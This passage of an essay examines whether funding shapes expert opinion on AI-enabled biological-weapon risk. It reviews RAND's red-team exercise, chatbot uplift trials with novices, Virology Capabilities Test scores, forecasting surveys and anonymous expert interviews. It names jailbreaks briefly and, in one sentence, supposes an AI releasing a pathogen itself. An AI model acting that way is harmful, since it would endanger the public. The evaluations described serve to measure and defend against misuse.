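Defenders of the grants can say that the recipients were worried about biological weapons before they received the money. Yassif, for example, had already worked at NTI and on threat reduction at the Pentagon. The Examiner also notes that donors often back people who already agree with them. This is a good answer to the suggestion that the money changed anyone's mind, but not to the complaint about selection, because a funder can shift the balance of opinion in a field just by choosing whom to support.

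Other funders had also neglected the subject. Coefficient Giving deliberately looks for neglected causes, so it will often be the largest donor to whatever it supports, and some of this research would probably not exist without its money. But a researcher who loses its support may have no other source of funding, and so may be less free to disagree with it. The organisation is now trying to attract more donors. Across all its causes, it directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025. New donors will reduce researchers' dependence on Coefficient Giving only if some of them choose grants themselves, because those who join a fund it runs mostly leave that choice to it.

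The third reply is that the grants are public. Open Philanthropy listed them individually, including some of only a few tens of thousands of dollars, which is more than many private donors do. But Coefficient Giving acknowledged in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that its early "radical transparency didn't scale well". It has replaced its central database with a separate set of featured grants for each fund, so it is harder for outsiders to add up what a single institution has received. Disclosure also reveals little about how a gift is used when the recipient's president can spend it as he likes.

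None of this shows whether the money biases research. A better test is whether researchers in this group publish results that weaken the case for funding them.

### RAND's red-team exercise

RAND published such a result three months after receiving the $10.5 million. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise in which small teams played terrorists or other malicious groups planning a biological attack. Twelve teams of three worked on four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. Of three additional teams, two had little biological expertise or experience with chatbots, and one was highly experienced with chatbots but not with biology or operations.

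The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Four experts in biology and four in security then rated each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). The researchers combined the ratings for biological and operational feasibility using a geometric mean, so a low rating for either sharply lowered the overall score. They found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a chatbot. The chatbots' troubling answers mostly repeated what was already on the internet.

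The exercise had just four internet-only teams, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. The models also dated from summer 2023, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

Open Philanthropy's gifts do not prove that it paid for this exercise, but RAND had an obvious reason to keep such a large donor happy. RAND nevertheless advertised the study in a newsletter item, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The timing was also awkward, because Biden's order had just told companies to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. The study gave critics of that requirement something to cite, but it also called for more testing, which the order's supporters could cite.

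### The laboratory trial

A written plan cannot show whether someone can carry it out. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the practical skill of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use chatbots and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks using harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that cannot replicate by itself.

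Four people with chatbots (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with chatbots reducing success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the research team's summary, says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

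The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to succeed. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The chatbots looked more useful on individual tasks. In the cell-culture task, 69% of chatbot users succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task was a factor of about 1.4, but with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbot users also got further through the intermediate steps.

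Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and 40% of the participants with access to them never uploaded an image, though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. Nobody had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks and would now have better models.

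Sentinel Bio, which promotes DNA synthesis screening, sponsored the trial along with the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies. Coefficient Giving is not a named sponsor, so the trial is a test of the influence of the wider circle of funders, not of Coefficient Giving's own. Staff from RAND, SecureBio and several AI companies also helped design or run the trial. Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests.

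A large effect would have helped a sponsor that funds biosecurity argue that its work was urgent, while a small one suited sponsors that sell chatbots. The small effect found was therefore unwelcome to only some sponsors, and even Sentinel lost little, because the case for screening DNA orders does not depend on AI.

The researchers consulted the sponsors on the trial's design but kept the final say over it. The sponsors also had a limited role in publication, which required approval from an advisory board that included one representative each from Sentinel and the Frontier Model Forum. This approval was required partly to prevent the release of hazardous information. But the researchers had registered the trial in advance, so others would have had some chance of noticing if the results had never been published.

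Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, that the trial's result had surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That is hard to reconcile with the idea of a closed circle of people who only confirm one another's fears.

### A study that did find uplift

The same month, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities reported a large effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). Novices answered biology questions and solved problems on a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the hardest. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with chatbots and without them. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, did the coding tasks either with chatbots or without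 them.

Access to chatbots raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is closer to 3.4, which is still large. Novices with chatbots beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests for which the researchers had expert scores. The chatbots alone often scored higher than the novices who used them.

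The study has weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the test questions online, and a mistake in the instructions affected one of the virology tasks, the only test on which the chatbot users did slightly worse. Nearly 90% of chatbot users gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards, but this does not show that the safeguards would have failed to block a request for help making a weapon.

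Funding is a poor explanation for the difference between this study and the laboratory trial. Both used models from roughly the same period and involved some of the same people. Jasper Götting of SecureBio co-authored the Zhang study and also sat on the committee that decided which participants had completed enough of the laboratory trial for a secondary analysis. The tasks differed much more than the people did, because a chatbot can answer a written question almost by itself but cannot keep cells alive. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, also treats the two papers as parts of a single account.

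A professional stake is more likely to show in how researchers interpret their results. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be lowering the barrier of "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge", and cite Ouagrham-Gormley's book. Tests on a computer are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, and the researchers say that its effect in a physical laboratory remains an open question. SecureBio, which helped write one of the tests and evaluates models for AI companies, benefits if people take scores on such tests seriously. Hong and colleagues were more restrained, although they too highlighted a positive trend that their main result did not establish.

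### What unwelcome results leave open

The two null results are good evidence that researchers in this circle can publish findings that weaken the case for alarm. RAND's result is the stronger evidence about funder influence, because RAND had accepted millions of dollars from a donor worried about AI.

Researchers rarely lose funding because of a null result about one generation of models. Mouton and colleagues recommended tests with more models and more people. Righetti wants a large trial about every six months, followed by harder studies of whether AI helps teams of experts. Righetti says that finding staff is a bigger obstacle than the $1.9 million cost of the laboratory trial. These proposals are sensible because the models keep improving and old results soon lose their value. They also mean that a finding that AI does not yet add to the risk can justify the next grant almost as well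 as a finding that it does. Researchers could guard against this by saying beforehand which results would persuade them to test less often.

A funder can shape the debate by paying for one kind of question, even if researchers are free to report what they find. All three studies tested whether chatbots help people who lack some of the skills needed for an attack. None measured how much useful biology the safeguards prevent, or whether the same money would save more lives if spent on ordinary infectious diseases.

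If Coefficient Giving has overestimated the risk of AI-enabled biological attacks, it may find it hard to notice. It says that formal cost-effectiveness analysis is less helpful for goals like reducing the risk of bioterrorism, so it relies more on qualitative comparisons. It also acknowledges that philanthropy has poor feedback loops, since nothing forces a donor to stop the way a lack of profit eventually forces a company to close. The absence of an attack would not reveal the error, because its grantees could reasonably claim some of the credit.

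## Surveys and forecasts that could show whether stakes predict opinions

Most of the opinions in the cases so far came from people who volunteered them or whom journalists chose to call. A survey can put the same question to many specialists, and if it also records who employs and funds them, it can show whether people with different stakes give different answers. Three surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, do some of this.

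### The 2025 forecasting study

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They put the same question to 22 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Participants then estimated how the risk would change in 13 scenarios in which language models reached some new level of ability, and how much safeguards would lower it.

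The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% in a separate scenario where AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's refusals), and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

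The Forecasting Research Institute recruited faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity alone and 8 in laboratory biology alone. The institute's summary gives no separate forecasts for these groups, or for people with different employers or funders. Even if it did, the eight experts in laboratory biology alone would be too few for a reliable comparison. Expertise is also only a rough guide to professional stakes, since a laboratory biologist may or may not depend on biosecurity grants.

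Superforecasters are a partial substitute, because they lose no grant or mandate if AI turns out to be harmless. Their forecasts were similar to the experts'. They also expected safeguards to remove much of the risk, so the experts probably don't trust DNA screening only because their field promotes it. But superforecasters who know little about viruses have to rely on what specialists write, and may have absorbed their biases.

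Nobody will be able to score these forecasts for a long time. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that would favour an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of only about 1.01. Ten years without one would raise the factor to about 1.13, which should still hardly change anyone's mind.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The 1.5% scenario refers to the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio created with researchers at the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to TIME. It measures practical knowledge that people usually pick up from colleagues. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Each question presents an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and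 edited the questions, and SecureBio discarded those that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322.

SecureBio gave each virologist questions in the areas they said they knew best, and the virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The answer key represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individuals were worse than expected at identifying it. The low human score therefore does not mean that virologists are bad at their jobs, since in a real laboratory they would ask a colleague.

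Models have since improved. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in SecureBio's testing, higher than any virologist who had taken the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group that June, scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

In the forecasting study, AI had to match the best of five teams of virologists, a higher bar than matching the average individual. The median participant expected this to happen after 2030. Williams and colleagues checked with SecureBio and found that o3 had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

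SecureBio, which AI companies pay for evaluations, is also connected to the forecasting study. Its researcher Seth Donoughe helped create the test and co-authored the study. The participants chose the 1.5% themselves, but a stake can influence how a question is framed, including which tests it asks about, without affecting any answer.

### Why the forecasters were wrong

Unfamiliarity with language models is a simpler explanation than professional interest for why a virologist would expect AI to trail virologists until after 2030. That prediction flatters the profession, but the superforecasters, who have no such profession to defend, also expected AI to take until about 2030 to catch up. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part in its test whether a model that matched them would make them more productive. Almost all expected large gains, but all said they did not currently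 use language models in their work.

Respondents to the same institute's next survey made the opposite error. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the 2025 laboratory trial, in which chatbots gave novices no measurable advantage on the three core tasks combined. The table shows the median prediction for the share of novices who would complete all three.

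| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so a general tendency to underestimate AI cannot explain both errors. They seem to have expected a closer link between knowledge and practical success than there was.

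It suits the virologists' profession to say that laboratory skill is the main obstacle and that chatbots add little to the published literature. Their median forecast contradicted the first claim. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with only the internet, which implies that the open literature is already quite dangerous in amateur hands. But people who do a task every day may forget how hard it was to learn. Their forecasts fit the second claim somewhat better, because they expected chatbots to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected it to double. Neither pattern is firm, since there were only 17 virologists and the differences between their forecasts and everyone else's were not statistically significant.

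Parry and colleagues concluded that forecasting skill may matter more than specialist knowledge for predictions like these. The finding is convenient for an institute that works with superforecasters, but the researchers warn against drawing definite conclusions from a single noisy result.

Three months later, 65 of the participants learned the trial's outcome and again estimated the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range of opinion narrowed considerably. Many specialists were therefore willing to revise their estimates in response to new evidence, although a change this small would not threaten anyone's funding. Parry and colleagues report the changes only for the whole sample, so it is unclear whether some professions were less willing to revise than others.

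This second survey also casts doubt on the 1.5% figure from the first. AI had already matched the virologist team by then, yet the median forecast was again 0.3%, even though the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Differences between the two samples may explain some of this. Forecasters who saw a model pass the test may also have decided that passing mattered less than they had thought. That could be a sensible correction or a way to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, and it is hard to tell which unless people say beforehand what would change their minds.

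### A larger gap in 2022

Experts and superforecasters had disagreed much more in an earlier tournament, held before ChatGPT came out. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the two groups gave similar odds of a natural pathogen killing at least a tenth of humanity, with medians of 0.85% for biorisk experts and 1% for superforecasters. For an engineered pathogen, the experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.8%. For human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, the experts' estimate was 1% and the superforecasters' was 0.01%.

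The experts also gave higher odds than the superforecasters on two questions about natural pathogens. They put the risk of extinction from one at 0.01%, against 0.0018%, and the risk of one killing more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period at 8.1%, against 3.6%. They may have been more pessimistic about pathogens in general. But the gap was by far the widest on extinction from an engineered pathogen. That kind of threat attracts people to work on catastrophic risk, and the organisers had recruited some of the experts through groups devoted to such work. There were 14 biorisk experts at the start, eight of them graduate students, and only seven completed the final survey. Williams warns that they do not represent the field. The 2025 study recruited more widely and found no such gap, which suggests that much of the difference in 2022 came from who took part. But it also asked about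 a far smaller disaster and a single year, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

The 2022 experts' more specific forecasts did not support their general alarm. They expected no biological weapon to kill 100,000 people or more by 2050, while superforecasters allowed for a small chance. Williams suggests that the experts may have failed to connect their overall estimates with specific ways a disaster could happen, or may have been thinking of ways the tournament did not cover, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. The second explanation is possible, but we would also expect it from people who were worried first and looked for a mechanism afterwards.

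### What anonymous experts said

None of these surveys can show what specialists don't say in public. The interviews by 80,000 Hours are more useful here because anonymity makes it less risky to express an awkward opinion. The interviewees worked for governments, foundations, universities and companies, and all were at least mid-career. Some, but not all, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good.

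If experts had been keeping quiet about their doubts about AI because of a professional stake, they should have voiced them when answering anonymously. At least four of the 12 published answers do play down chatbots or the excitement about them. One expert thought language models offered nothing that people could not already find with Google, and that biology was too messy for machines to master as they had mastered chess. Another had heard for 20 years that each new technology would turn everyone into a potential bioterrorist. Others were much more worried. One feared that attackers would soon learn from AI not only how to do things but also which questions to ask, which this expert thought most of them did not know.

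The experts 80,000 Hours spoke to disagreed widely even when anonymous, so fear for their careers cannot be the main reason for the public disagreement. But none of them claimed that AI posed no new danger, and even the one who dismissed chatbots completely was concerned about biological AI models. This may be because the danger is real, or because they all already worked in biosecurity.

For *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*, 80,000 Hours chose people it considered trustworthy and established. It has its own stake as a careers organisation that encourages people to work on preventing pandemics, and it calls catastrophic pandemics one of the world's most pressing problems. It thanks Anemone Franz and Tessa Alexanian, who also produce a newsletter about organisations in the field, for working on the interviews. The two were well placed to find knowledgeable people, but less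 likely to find a microbiologist who thinks the whole field is a mistake. Still, 80,000 Hours published sceptics who called the discussion alarmist, even though their views did not help it recruit.

Two experts in similar positions gave very different answers. One said that their priorities had hardly changed and that the field should "keep doing what we are doing but with renewed urgency", which is comfortable advice for anyone already doing the work. The other admitted that many people in biosecurity, themselves included, had mostly carried on as before, that some should probably stop and turn to AI, and that nobody was yet an established expert on the subject. This second answer is harder to explain by a professional stake.

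Anonymity also hides the experts' professional stakes. 80,000 Hours did not label the answers by type of employer, so readers cannot tell whether the grantmakers were more worried than the academics. It also numbered the experts differently in each part of the series, which makes them harder to identify but prevents readers from comparing one person's answers on different subjects.

### A study that would settle more

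A better study would record participants' stakes as carefully as their opinions. Researchers would ask participants who employs them, how much of their salary depends on grants, who funds those grants, and whether they own shares in AI or biodefense companies. To protect participants' identities, the researchers would publish results only for sufficiently large groups. Before collecting any answers, they would register which opinions they expect each stake to encourage and leave out any stake that could encourage opposing opinions.

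The groups would have to be much bigger than those in existing surveys. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the outbreak risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold range. If opinions vary that much within each group (and are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale), researchers would need about 200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference between two groups. Recruiting some participants from the membership lists of scientific societies would bring in biologists who have never worked on biosecurity. Researchers could also tell a random half of the participants that their names would appear beside their answers. If the named half gave answers that better suited their professional interests than the anonymous half did, the difference would measure how much people hold back when they are named.

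Some of the questions need to have answers within a year or two. Williams recommends asking, for example, what share of DNA companies screen orders voluntarily, and Parry and colleagues have already collected forecasts for repeats of the laboratory trial. The median prediction for novices with chatbots was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Checking the forecasts' accuracy would help separate bias from expertise. If people whose grants depend on the threat predict more uplift than others and turn out to be right, they probably know more. If they repeatedly predict too much, the cause could be their interests or the way people enter the field.

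Following the same people as they change jobs would distinguish between those two explanations, because it would compare each person's views with their own earlier ones. It would also need fewer participants, since the large differences between individuals would matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute announced plans in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* for a panel that would repeatedly question experts about AI progress. Such a panel could add questions about biology and record when a member moved from a university to an AI company, or from a government to a foundation.

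A change of opinion after a change of job would still be ambiguous. People may move because their views have already shifted, so the panel would need several answers from before the move. It would also help to follow people who narrowly missed out on the same jobs or grants. New employees also learn things that outsiders cannot see, and may have good reasons to change their minds about the company's models. The researchers should therefore also ask about matters on which the new job provides no special information. Suppose a biologist who joins an AI company soon becomes more supportive of rules for DNA suppliers and less supportive of rules for AI developers, while the rejected applicants do not. Inside knowledge of the models could explain the change of view on AI developers, but it could hardly explain the change on DNA suppliers.
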